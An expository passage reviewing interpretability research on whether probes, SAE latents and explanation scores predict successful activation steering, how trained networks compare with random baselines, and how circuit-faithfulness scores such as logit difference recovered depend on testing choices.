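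In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference between averages than the best probe was. Repeating the comparison at ten depths in each model gave the same result in 59 of 60 cases. The exact optimum was less stable. For sentiment, a direction between the two ends of the family steered 27–56% more strongly than the difference between averages, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched. The family comes from a formula, so the results may not carry over exactly to probes trained in the usual way. Equal disruption on neutral text also doesn't guarantee equal disruption on the task.

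Researchers also use probe accuracy to decide which layer to steer. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) tests this in speech models and finds that probe accuracy predicts steering benefit in some cases but not others. The rank correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and its steering benefit was 0.004 for speaker gender in Whisper and 0.64 for age in HuBERT, where the best layer for probing was next to the best layer for steering.

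Some readouts predict steering much better. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses one aligned with the model's own output layer, and reports correlations with steering effects of 0.72 to 0.87. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, continents scored up to 0.70 on this readout, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77. Concepts involving odd and even numbers scored below 0.05, and steering typically moved the probability by less than 0.01. Ordinary probes probably predict steering less well because they can use any direction that separates the classes, including ones that have little influence on the next token.

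### Input and output scores for SAE latents

Arad and colleagues looked for a similar way to tell which SAE latents will steer well. They first multiplied a latent's decoder column by the model's output matrix, a technique called the logit lens, and kept the 20 tokens that the column promotes most directly.

The input score measures whether the latent responds to those same tokens. Arad and colleagues take up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the latent and find the most strongly activating token in each. The score is the share of these tokens that are on the list of 20.

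The output score measures whether amplifying the latent makes the model produce them. They give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and amplify the latent by a large factor. They then take the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions and calculate:

(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is this value minus the value without the intervention. Because the vocabulary is so large, the first factor is close to 1 for any likely token, so the score is roughly the probability that the intervention gives to the most likely token on the list.

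The two scores can be almost opposite:

- A latent at layer 8 whose list consists of forms of "primary" has an input score of 0.822 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering did nothing recognizable. Strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from the word "primary".
- The hair latent, at layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. It produced the sentence about the girl in the crowd.

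Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Latents in the first half of each model mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third. Few latents scored highly on both, and those that did could steer oddly. For example, one whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

The measure of steering success was the number of the 20 listed tokens that appeared in each short continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all latents and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no significant improvement. Later-layer latents averaged about 0.8 without the output-score filter, so picking later layers does not account for the whole gain.

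They then ran the AxBench test on Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Choosing the right latents explains only part of the two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues attribute to it. Their SAEs already scored higher than Wu and colleagues' before they removed any latents, and this difference accounts for about 29% of the total gain at layer 20 and 75% at layer 31. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the difference. Filtering raised the score over their own baseline by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filtered averages leave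 out every concept whose latent failed the filter, while the ReFT-r1 averages cover all 500, so the last two rows do not compare the methods on the same set of concepts.

Still, when Wang and colleagues used the output score to filter features in their own SAEs, average steering scores rose by 71% to 80% in three models. That the output score predicts steering is less surprising given that computing it involves steering the model on one prompt for one token.

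Khan and colleagues tried to predict steering without running the model. Their target was the smallest steering strength at which a latent raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. Latents whose decoder columns had close neighbours generally needed less strength. The rank correlation between neighbour density and required strength was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, −0.29 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B.

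Their explanation is that adding one column also pushes the activation along every similar column. If two columns have a cosine similarity of 0.6, a push of 10 along one is also a push of 6 along the other. This is plausible, and it means that a latent can be easy to steer with partly because the push also acts along the columns of similar latents. Easy steering is therefore weak evidence that this particular latent controls refusal.

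### Do better-explained SAEs steer better?

Wang and colleagues compared explanation scores with steering scores across 90 SAEs. They trained 30 SAEs for each of three models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they averaged the SAEBench explanation score over its latents and the AxBench steering score over a sample of 100 latents.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is based on whether the SAE with the higher explanation score in each pair also had the higher steering score. Without ties, tau is the share of pairs where the two orders agree minus the share where they disagree. Tau was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419), so the two scores ranked about 65% of the 4,005 pairs the same way, compared with 50% expected by chance.

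The link between explanation scores and steering success was strongest in the sparsest SAEs. Tau was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active latents per token and slightly negative among those with 520 or 820, although each group contained only 15 SAEs. Explanation scores are therefore a weak guide to which SAE will steer better. Wang and colleagues compared averages for whole SAEs, so their result is little evidence about single latents.

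Next, they selected latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Average steering scores rose from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma-2-2B and from 0.142 to 0.289 in Gemma-2-9B. Some of this increase may come from the selection itself, because they tested steering with several groups of latents and kept the best group for each SAE.

After selection, tau fell to −0.069, which is indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the latents that steer most effectively. But this tau compares explanation scores with the percentage gain from selection, not with the steering score after selection. Suppose selection raises one SAE from 0.10 to 0.30 and a better-explained one from 0.20 to 0.40. The better-explained SAE still steers better, but its gain is 100% and the other's is 200%. The near-zero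 tau therefore shows that explanation scores don't predict how much an SAE benefits from selection. It doesn't show whether they predict how well the selected latents steer.

Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that SAEs did badly on AxBench because the labels were poor. If the label is wrong, a latent can steer the model perfectly towards its real concept and still get a concept rating of zero. Wu and colleagues partly agree, saying that Neuronpedia's automatic labels often describe single tokens and miss broader ideas.

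Jørgensen and Hansen replaced these labels with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each pair of latent and tag, they measured how well the latent's activity predicted which posts had the tag, using a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with output scores under 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs from each site.

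With these labels, latents from several sites steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that scored about 0.6 in AxBench, though prompting still did better. Removing the output-score filter lowered performance only modestly, so most of the improvement came from matching latents to labels by their activations. Even with their original Neuronpedia labels, the selected latents steered better than random ones.

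This is compatible with AxBench, where choosing latents by detection didn't improve steering at all, because the two studies chose latents differently. Wu and colleagues were given a concept and had to use the best latent they could find for it, however poor the match, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched thousands of possible pairs and kept only the best. Their concepts were also easier to steer towards, since prompting scored higher on them too. Their results show that some latents have accurate human labels and steer towards the labelled concept, but not that an SAE will have such a latent for a concept chosen in advance.

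They also found that the AxBench judge sometimes gave a concept rating of 0 to text that was clearly about the labelled topic. Some low steering scores may therefore be due to the judge's errors as well as the label.

### Near-perfect detection with weak control

In several experiments from 2026, researchers tried to control a model's behaviour using a concept it represents clearly. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-2B questions about real and invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.000. The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

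The difference between average activations on invented and real entities also separated the two perfectly. Adding this difference to the activations made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. A second detection direction, built from the output weights of cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately", reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%. A third, built from the weights of words used in refusals, was only a moderate detector, with an AUROC of about 0.7.

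Galeone and colleagues then rotated the cautious-words direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. On a harder set of questions, the model's refusals rose from 40% without steering to 73% with the rotated direction for obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions. The steered model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. There is no good evidence that the rotation caused this useful improvement, because they did not compare the rotated direction with the unrotated one on the same questions. In an earlier test with 20 invented entities, the model refused 85% of the time with the unrotated direction and 90% with the rotated one, a difference of one question.

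The cosine between the detection and refusal directions was 0.12, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports similarly low average cosines, 0.025 to 0.037, between probes for human values and the directions that steered those values. These low values are weak evidence about whether other detectors would steer, because many different directions can detect the same thing. Galeone and colleagues found that their two detection directions, both almost perfect, had a cosine of just 0.11 with each other. They also tested whether the cosine predicts steerability and concluded that it doesn't.

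Steering can also work much better on some questions than on others. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards saying that they didn't know the answer to factual questions. Steering raised the share of "don't know" responses by 18 to 44 percentage points when the model's answers were wrong and varied, but by only 2 to 5 points when they were wrong and consistent.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the finding from behavioural economics that people take different risks after a loss depending on whether it is still on paper or has been realized, for example by closing the account. They built a direction at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B from 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the outcome was on paper or realized. The direction separated the two kinds of outcome on new prompts, including a set that another model had written.

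They then steered along this direction while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level between 1 and 5. The median change was zero at every steering strength. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs when they steered towards "realized", but it also rose by 12 francs when they steered the opposite way. If the direction controlled risk-taking, steering in opposite ways should have had opposite effects.

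Their positive control makes this null result hard to interpret. They asked the model directly whether each outcome was realized or on paper. Strong steering raised the share of "realized" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8%, and accuracy was close to chance with or without steering. If the intervention barely affects the model's answer to the direct question, we should not expect it to affect a wager that depends on that answer. The experiment shows that adding this direction at this layer and token position doesn't control risk-taking, but it is weak evidence that the model makes its choices without using the concept.

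In Jisun's experiments, steering partly succeeded for affective empathy, meaning emotional warmth in a reply. Here the scoring classifier passed its positive control by clearly distinguishing replies to emotional prompts from replies to neutral ones. Adding the affective direction raised the score by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 2 in Qwen2.5-7B, about 26% of the natural gap between the two kinds of reply. The gain was 8% of the gap in Llama-3.1-8B and 4% in Gemma-2-9B. It is unclear whether people would notice the change, because six volunteers judged calibration pairs at close to chance and Jisun couldn't use their ratings of the steered replies.

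### When the same direction does both

Galeone and colleagues found a single direction that could both detect and control one behaviour in Gemma-2-2B. When asked for data in JSON, the model always wrapped its answer in code-block marks. The researchers computed the direction by subtracting the output weights for these marks from those for an opening brace, which begins clean JSON. This direction separated wrapped from clean answers almost perfectly. Adding it at layers 20 to 25 removed the wrapping from the answers to all 32 test queries and left every answer correct. None of 100 random directions of the same length had any effect.

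This example is a special case because the behaviour is a choice between two next tokens, and the direction is the difference between those tokens' output weights. Near the end of the model, the activation's value along that direction is roughly how much the model prefers one token to the other, so it can be used both to predict the choice and to change it, almost by construction. A direction built from the average activations on wrapped and clean answers was nearly perpendicular to this one.

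Srivastav's language direction is a better example because it comes from activations alone. Srivastav recorded activations on 20,000 pairs of sentences with the same meaning in English and Chinese, found the main directions of variation at each layer, and kept the one that best separated the two languages. The direction passed the random-direction test, and steering with it at layer 17 produced 95% Chinese text with little repetition. The method also worked between English and Spanish, which use the same script. In one case, Llama-3.2-1B had refused a harmful request in Spanish, and steering changed the language of the refusal to English.

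However, the layer 17 result used a strength of 3, and the comparison with random directions used 5. A strength of 1 would already move an English activation as far along the direction as the average difference between the languages. Success at the larger strengths doesn't show that differences of the normal size determine the model's language.

Srivastav's ablation experiment is more informative about whether the model uses the language direction because it removes the signal instead of exaggerating it. Normally, 89% of the characters in Qwen's responses to Chinese prompts were Chinese. Removing the direction at an early or middle layer left that share unchanged, but removing it at the last layer lowered the share to 18%, and the model mostly wrote English. The model therefore depends on this direction for its choice of language, at least at the last layer. Although ablation gave the clearest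 evidence of use at that layer, steering there was unreliable and often led to repetitive text.

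## Comparing scores with those of random networks and random features

Researchers compare steering vectors with random directions, and explanation scores and probe accuracies need a similar baseline. If an untrained network scores as high as a trained one, a high score alone doesn't show that researchers have found something the trained network learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly explain a classifier's decision, by replacing the classifier's weights with random ones. Some popular methods still produced almost the same map, so those maps could not show what the classifier had learned.

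*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 warning from neuroscience about failing to correct for multiple tests. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and got significant results from a standard analysis without that correction. The paper repeats the exercise with 300 sentences from film reviews and a BERT network with random weights. Some components of the activations correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted sentiment with some success. A correction for multiple tests would probably remove those correlations, but it would not help with results that are far above chance and yet no better than a random network's. Explanation scores have this problem.

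### Explanation scores in untrained transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (ICLR 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model.

| Version | Weights | Token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) |
|---|---|---|
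| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Trained |
| Re-randomized throughout | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Step 0 | Pythia's own weights before training | Pythia's own embeddings before training |
| Noise input | Trained | A new random vector every time a token occurs |

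For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents and used Llama 3.1 70B to write and judge the descriptions. Their main score was the AUC for fuzzing, the test based on marked tokens.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the results for the trained network and all three random networks overlapped. Only the noise-input version was close to chance. The random networks scored lower than the trained one in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Detection scores followed a similar pattern.

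The latents from the random networks show why they scored so well. In the step-0 version of the largest model, one latent responds to the word "papers", whether the text is about abrasive papers, students' papers or vehicle papers. Another responds to "trainers", whether the word means tennis coaches or running shoes. In a re-randomized network, a latent at layer 20 responds to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". A judge who knows that a latent responds to "papers" only has to check whether that word is marked.

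The noise-input result shows that the score can fall. When a token has no consistent vector, a latent has no stable pattern to follow, and the descriptions fail. So fuzzing can distinguish latents that a description can predict from those it can't, but it doesn't show whether the model learned a pattern or the pattern was already in the text.

The score is also not very sensitive to the quality of the SAE. On the 1-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained very small SAEs with an expansion factor of 2 and only four active latents per token. These reconstructed the activations much less accurately than the standard SAEs but had similar explanation scores. Reducing the training data from a billion tokens to a million did lower the scores, especially in later layers.

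### How widely a latent's activation spreads over tokens

One measure did separate trained from random networks. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the texts that activated it most strongly and calculated what share of its total activation fell on each distinct token. They then computed the entropy of these shares:

*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ

Here *p*ₜ is the share of a latent's activation that falls on token *t*. If all of the activation falls on "papers", *H* is 0. If it is spread equally over eight different tokens, *H* is 3 bits.

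In the trained networks, average entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. The random networks tended to have lower entropy, which did not rise in the same way. Latents at layer 20 of a random network still mostly detected particular tokens.

Entropy is more useful as evidence of abstraction when it is compared with the explanation score for each latent. High entropy alone is not enough, because the noise-input version also had consistently high entropy, and its latents responded to many tokens with no describable pattern. In random networks, latents that responded to a wider variety of tokens generally had worse scores. The trained network also had latents that responded to many different tokens but still had accurate descriptions. An average explanation score doesn't show this difference, because a "papers" latent and an "economic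 development" latent can both score well.

Entropy can also miss things the model learned. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports over a hundred latents in one SAE that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context. One that responds to "the" in mathematical writing also makes words like "denominator" more likely. Such a latent has low entropy, but it depends on the surrounding text and has a sensible effect on the output.

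### Small networks and structure from the input

Bricken and colleagues had already compared a trained network with a random one and reached a more favourable conclusion. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in a one-layer transformer and trained an SAE on the shuffled network. Many of the SAE's latents responded to single tokens such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or mathematical typesetting, and the researchers could not describe them sensibly. They concluded that training had created richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone could explain.

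According to Heap and colleagues, explanation scores also distinguished trained from random networks in that work. This conflicts less with their own results than it seems to, since they found a gap in their smallest models too. The growth of the SAEs with the model could explain why the gap closes in larger models, though their tests provide evidence against this. With an expansion factor of 64, the SAEs have about 33,000 latents for the smallest Pythia model and 262,000 for the largest, while the vocabulary has roughly 50,000 tokens. The larger SAEs can therefore have several latents per token, and Heap and colleagues suggest that more specific latents are easier to classify. But when they varied the expansion factor from 16 to 128 on the 160-million-parameter model, the scores stayed stable and the versions of the model kept their order. The very small SAEs on the 1-billion-parameter model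 also scored about as well as the standard ones.

The kind of data may also matter. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on transformers that process chess games, in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Many concepts in language are rare and tied to particular words, so a method that looks for rare patterns can find them even if the model has learned little. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or tied to a single move.

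There is also a good argument that the high scores in random networks are not errors at all. Suppose an activation is a sparse combination of concept vectors, *h* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the vectors and most entries of *z* are zero. A random layer that multiplies *h* by a matrix *W* gives:

*Wh* = (*WD*)*z*

The random layer changes the vectors, but *z* is the same list with the same zeros, so an SAE could find the same sparse pattern after the layer as before it. If the input separates "papers" from other words, the output will too.

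Real layers are not purely linear, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data and word vectors through a small random network with ReLU units. An SAE could rebuild the network's outputs with sparser latents than it used to rebuild the inputs, even when the inputs had no sparse structure. Random networks may therefore create some of the sparsity as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their results on Pythia.

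On this view, the SAE has correctly found a latent for "papers", and the description correctly predicts when it is active, which is what the explanation score measures. It would be a mistake to treat that score as evidence that training created the latent or that the model uses it.

Bricken and colleagues suggest getting around the problem by checking whether amplifying a latent produces text that fits its description. An SAE is trained only on activations at one place in the model, with no information about how later parts use them. If the text fits, that agreement has to come from the model, not just from patterns in the data. They found such agreement in the trained one-layer model, including for latents that respond to Arabic script.

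### Explained variance and feature recovery

Comparing a score with those of random networks shows whether it depends on what the language model learned. Whether the SAE has found the right features is a separate question, and it is hard to answer when nobody knows what those features are. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore began with artificial activations whose features they had chosen.

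They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding together about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They then trained SAEs of four designs, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so the settings matched the data exactly. They measured two things:

- **Explained variance** is 1 minus the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance of the activations. A value of 0.71 means that the error is 29% of the variance.
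- **Feature recovery** compares each true direction with the most similar decoder column. A feature counts as recovered if the cosine similarity is above a threshold such as 0.8.

When every feature was equally common, three of the four designs achieved fairly good reconstruction, with an explained variance of about 0.67, but recovered almost none of the features. A BatchTopK SAE, which limits the number of active latents across a batch of inputs, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, applies a strict limit to each input and recovered 99.9%, so it was possible to find the features.

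In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others, and all four designs had an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. The distribution of features helps explain this result. With the probabilities that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, and the rarest occur about once in 316,000 samples. Using a latent for such a rare feature would barely reduce an SAE's reconstruction error, but a researcher could still be looking for that feature.

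Explained variance may still be useful for comparing SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset in which features are correlated, as they probably are in real models. For eight SAEs, they report explained variance and the average similarity between each true feature and its closest latent. In 27 of the 28 possible pairs, the SAE with the higher explained variance also had the higher average similarity. However, the level of explained variance was misleading, since an SAE with a value of 0.80 had an average similarity of just 0.32.

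### SAEs with frozen parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized part of the SAE. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** each latent's decoder column stays at its random starting value, while the encoder learns freely.
- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that determine when latents activate stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
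- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder column can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The encoder learns freely.

Their main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. The explanation score was the judge's accuracy on 100 texts per latent, half of which activated the latent. For sparse probing, they picked the latent whose average activation differed most between texts with and without a concept, then trained a probe on that latent alone. They also tried the best five latents together.

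The last measure was causal editing, using the method of *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for testing whether researchers can change one fact in a model without changing related ones. *SAEBench* (2025) adapts it to SAEs. The researcher passes the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" through the SAE and trains a mask that determines which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The decoder then turns the edited latents back into an activation. A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact (cause) and how well it leaves related facts unchanged (isolation).

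According to the abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs on all three measures: 0.87 against 0.90 for explanation scores, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The full results for the BatchTopK design, averaged over three training runs, are less uniform.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
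|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The headline figures come from different baselines. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, which does much worse at editing, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which does worse at probing. No single baseline matches the fully trained SAE on both tasks.

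Explanation scores differed in a similar way. The soft-frozen SAE averaged 0.88, almost the same as the fully trained SAE. In the SAE with a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

Causal editing scores also look more alike than they are, because 0.5 is easy to reach. An edit that changes nothing scores 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, while one that replaces everything about Paris with Tokyo scores 1 for cause and 0 for isolation. Both average 0.5. The fully trained SAE scores 0.22 above that level, the frozen encoder 0.14 and the frozen decoder only 0.05.

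At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the fully trained SAE scored 0.512 and the soft-frozen one 0.509. In Llama-3-8B, the scores were 0.533 and 0.519. Both pairs of scores are close, but the fully trained SAE barely beat an edit that does nothing, so the test was unlikely to reveal a difference. *RAVEL* also points out that a failure to separate two facts can reflect how the model stores them, so low scores do not necessarily indicate a flaw in the SAE.

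Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with every baseline across all their models and layers. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing. Each SAE had only three runs, so the comparisons that were not significant are weak evidence that the SAEs perform equally well.

### How much a "random" SAE can learn

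The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline on most measures, and it also learns the most. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, which allows it to turn by up to about 37 degrees. The final direction can therefore be 0.8 times the random start plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction learned in training.

Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions is typically around 1/√2304, or 0.02. A decoder column that starts out unrelated to a concept has enough freedom to learn a cosine of 0.6 with it, almost 30 times the typical value for random directions.

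Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen SAE is still very unlikely to contain the true features. They calculate that an arbitrary feature has a chance below 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within 37 degrees of any starting direction. This is a good argument that the decoder columns don't closely match the true features. But the columns could still carry learned information about those features, and a latent may not need a close match to detect a concept or help to edit a fact.

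Their experiments with tighter limits are better evidence for their view. When each direction could turn by only about 18 degrees, the editing score was still 0.681, and the score for probing with one latent fell only slightly, from 0.659 to 0.637. So good editing scores require little movement, though they seem to require some, since an SAE whose decoder started from the same kind of random directions and could not move at all scored 0.562.

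Decoder columns also move little early in ordinary training. Korznikov and colleagues followed one ordinary SAE and found that, after 10% of training, its decoder columns typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with their starting directions. Its explained variance was already 0.82, compared with 0.86 at the end. The soft-frozen SAE may therefore be more like an ordinary SAE early in training than like a random one.

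In both frozen-decoder versions, the encoder is still trained, and it determines when each latent activates. Explanation scores and sparse probing use only these activations, so neither version is a baseline without learning for those two measures. The frozen encoder is closer to such a baseline, and it had the lowest score of the four for probing with one latent. However, its random directions are applied to activations from a trained language model, so its latents still reflect some of what that model learned.

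The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. A summary posted with it described the key parts of the baselines as never trained, which is wrong for the soft-frozen decoder. In the later version, for the ICML 2026 conference, Korznikov and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion that fits the evidence much better. They write that current metrics are not enough to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and that this is not a verdict against SAEs.

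### What follows from a tie

A tie with a random baseline is evidence about the metric, since the two SAEs or networks may still differ in ways the metric doesn't detect. Heap and colleagues found such a difference between trained and random Pythia networks when they measured the spread of activation over tokens.

The three-unit network shows that we sometimes learn little about an individual unit from a tie with a random baseline. If we replaced the hidden units' incoming weights with random ones, each unit would hold some multiple of *x*. Its activation would therefore correlate perfectly with *x* (apart from the sign), and a probe would be right every time. The original *h*₃ would score no better than these random units, but it does hold *x* and is the unit that passes *x* to the output.

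A network with random weights is a suitable baseline for claims about what the model learned. For claims about what an SAE learned about when its latents should activate, a suitable baseline is an SAE with a frozen encoder. Control tasks provide a similar baseline for probes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other baselines, such as a network with a single randomized block or a checkpoint from partway through training. It also notes that even methods for matching a network to an algorithm can succeed on random networks.

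Several of these baselines take little compute, but one random network is not enough for a significance test. As with Jisun's random directions, the number of comparisons limits how small the p-value can be. A trained network has to score higher than all of 20 random ones for the p-value to fall just below 0.05. Korznikov and colleagues similarly recommend training each baseline with several seeds and reporting the gap on each metric separately.

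*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network "a low bar". If a probe does much better on a trained network than on random ones, training made the probed information easier to read, but researchers still need an intervention to find out whether the model uses that information.

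## Faithfulness of circuits and of claimed algorithms

An intervention can test whether a model uses some piece of information, and it can also test a claim about how the model gets its answer. Such a claim can be about a circuit, meaning which components produce the answer, or about an algorithm, meaning which intermediate values the model calculates and how each one affects the answer.

To test a circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance remains. The circuit can pass even if nobody knows what its components compute. To test a claimed algorithm, they leave the rest of the model running, replace one internal value with the value it takes on another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. An algorithm can pass this test without anyone having studied most of the model's components.

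### Logit difference recovered

Much of this research uses a task called indirect object identification. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, receives the text "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" and should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once.

Makelov and colleagues summarize the circuit that researchers traced by hand for this task. Four attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in layers 7 and 8 write a signal at the last token. This signal marks whether the repeated name came first or second. "Name mover" heads in layers 9 to 11 read the signal, attend to the other name and copy that name to the output.

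The usual score for this circuit is the logit difference recovered. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities.

recovered = 100% × (*F*(correct) − *F*(incorrect)) / (*M*(correct) − *M*(incorrect))

*M* stands for the full model's logits, and *F* for the logits when the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a logit of 15.0 and "John" 11.5. The difference of 3.5, about average for this task, makes "Mary" 33 times as probable as "John". If the difference is 2.8 after the ablation, the circuit recovers 2.8 / 3.5 = 80% of it. A difference of 4.2 would give 120%, and −0.7, where the ablated model prefers "John", would give −20%.

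The ideal score is 100%, not the highest possible one. A circuit that scores 120% differs from the full model as much as one that scores 80%. In the 120% case, the ablation has probably removed something that normally counts against the right answer.

An average can hide large mismatches on individual prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.5. Both pairs average 2.25, so the score is 100%, although the circuit recovers 75% on the first prompt and 300% on the second. Averaging those two percentages instead would give 188%.

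### Six choices behind one score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six choices that researchers have to make when they test a circuit. It compares seven earlier studies, no two of which made all six in the same way.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Whole attention heads and MLP layers, single neurons, or sparse features |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
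| Replacement value | Zero, a mean, a value from another prompt, or noise |
| Token positions | All positions, or only specific ones |
| Direction | Remove the signal from a normal run, or restore it in a corrupted run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

A node is a component, such as an attention head, and ablating it changes what every later component receives from it. An edge is a connection between two components, so ablating it changes only what the later component receives from the earlier one. Replacing a value with one from another prompt is also called resampling. For this task, the other prompt has three different names and no right answer, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for".

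The last two choices affect what a high score means. If a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit in a normal run, information about the names can reach the output only through the circuit. If the researcher instead restores the circuit's normal values in a corrupted run, the information can also pass from the circuit to the output through other components.

The circuit for indirect objects originally scored 87% when tested with mean ablation of nodes at specific token positions. The 2024 study tested the same circuit in different ways.

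| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use resampled values instead of means | Lower (statistically significant only for nodes) |
| Ablate at every token position instead of specific ones | Lower |
| Calculate the mean from more prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages instead of the logit differences | Substantially higher |

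Some combinations scored above 100%, and others scored below 0%. The original researchers had described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, and when the test matched that description, the median score was well over 100%. This is surprising because edge ablation removes more than node ablation does, since it also cuts connections between circuit components if those connections are not in the circuit. Some of these connections presumably work against the right answer in the full model.

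The score also depended on the prompt. It was consistently higher when the repeated name came first in the opening clause than when it came second, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The formula can produce such extremes when the right name's lead over the wrong one is very small in the full model. If that lead is 0.01 in the full model and 2 in the circuit, the score is 20,000%. The circuit therefore reproduces the model's behavior fairly well on average, but not on many individual prompts.

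Some of the six choices follow from the claim. The researcher should ablate edges if the circuit consists of edges, and should ablate at specific token positions if the circuit specifies them. The replacement value depends on what counts as part of the task. Zero ablation removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include the mechanism that works this out. Mean ablation keeps that information, because it is the same on every prompt, and so tests only how the model chooses between the names.

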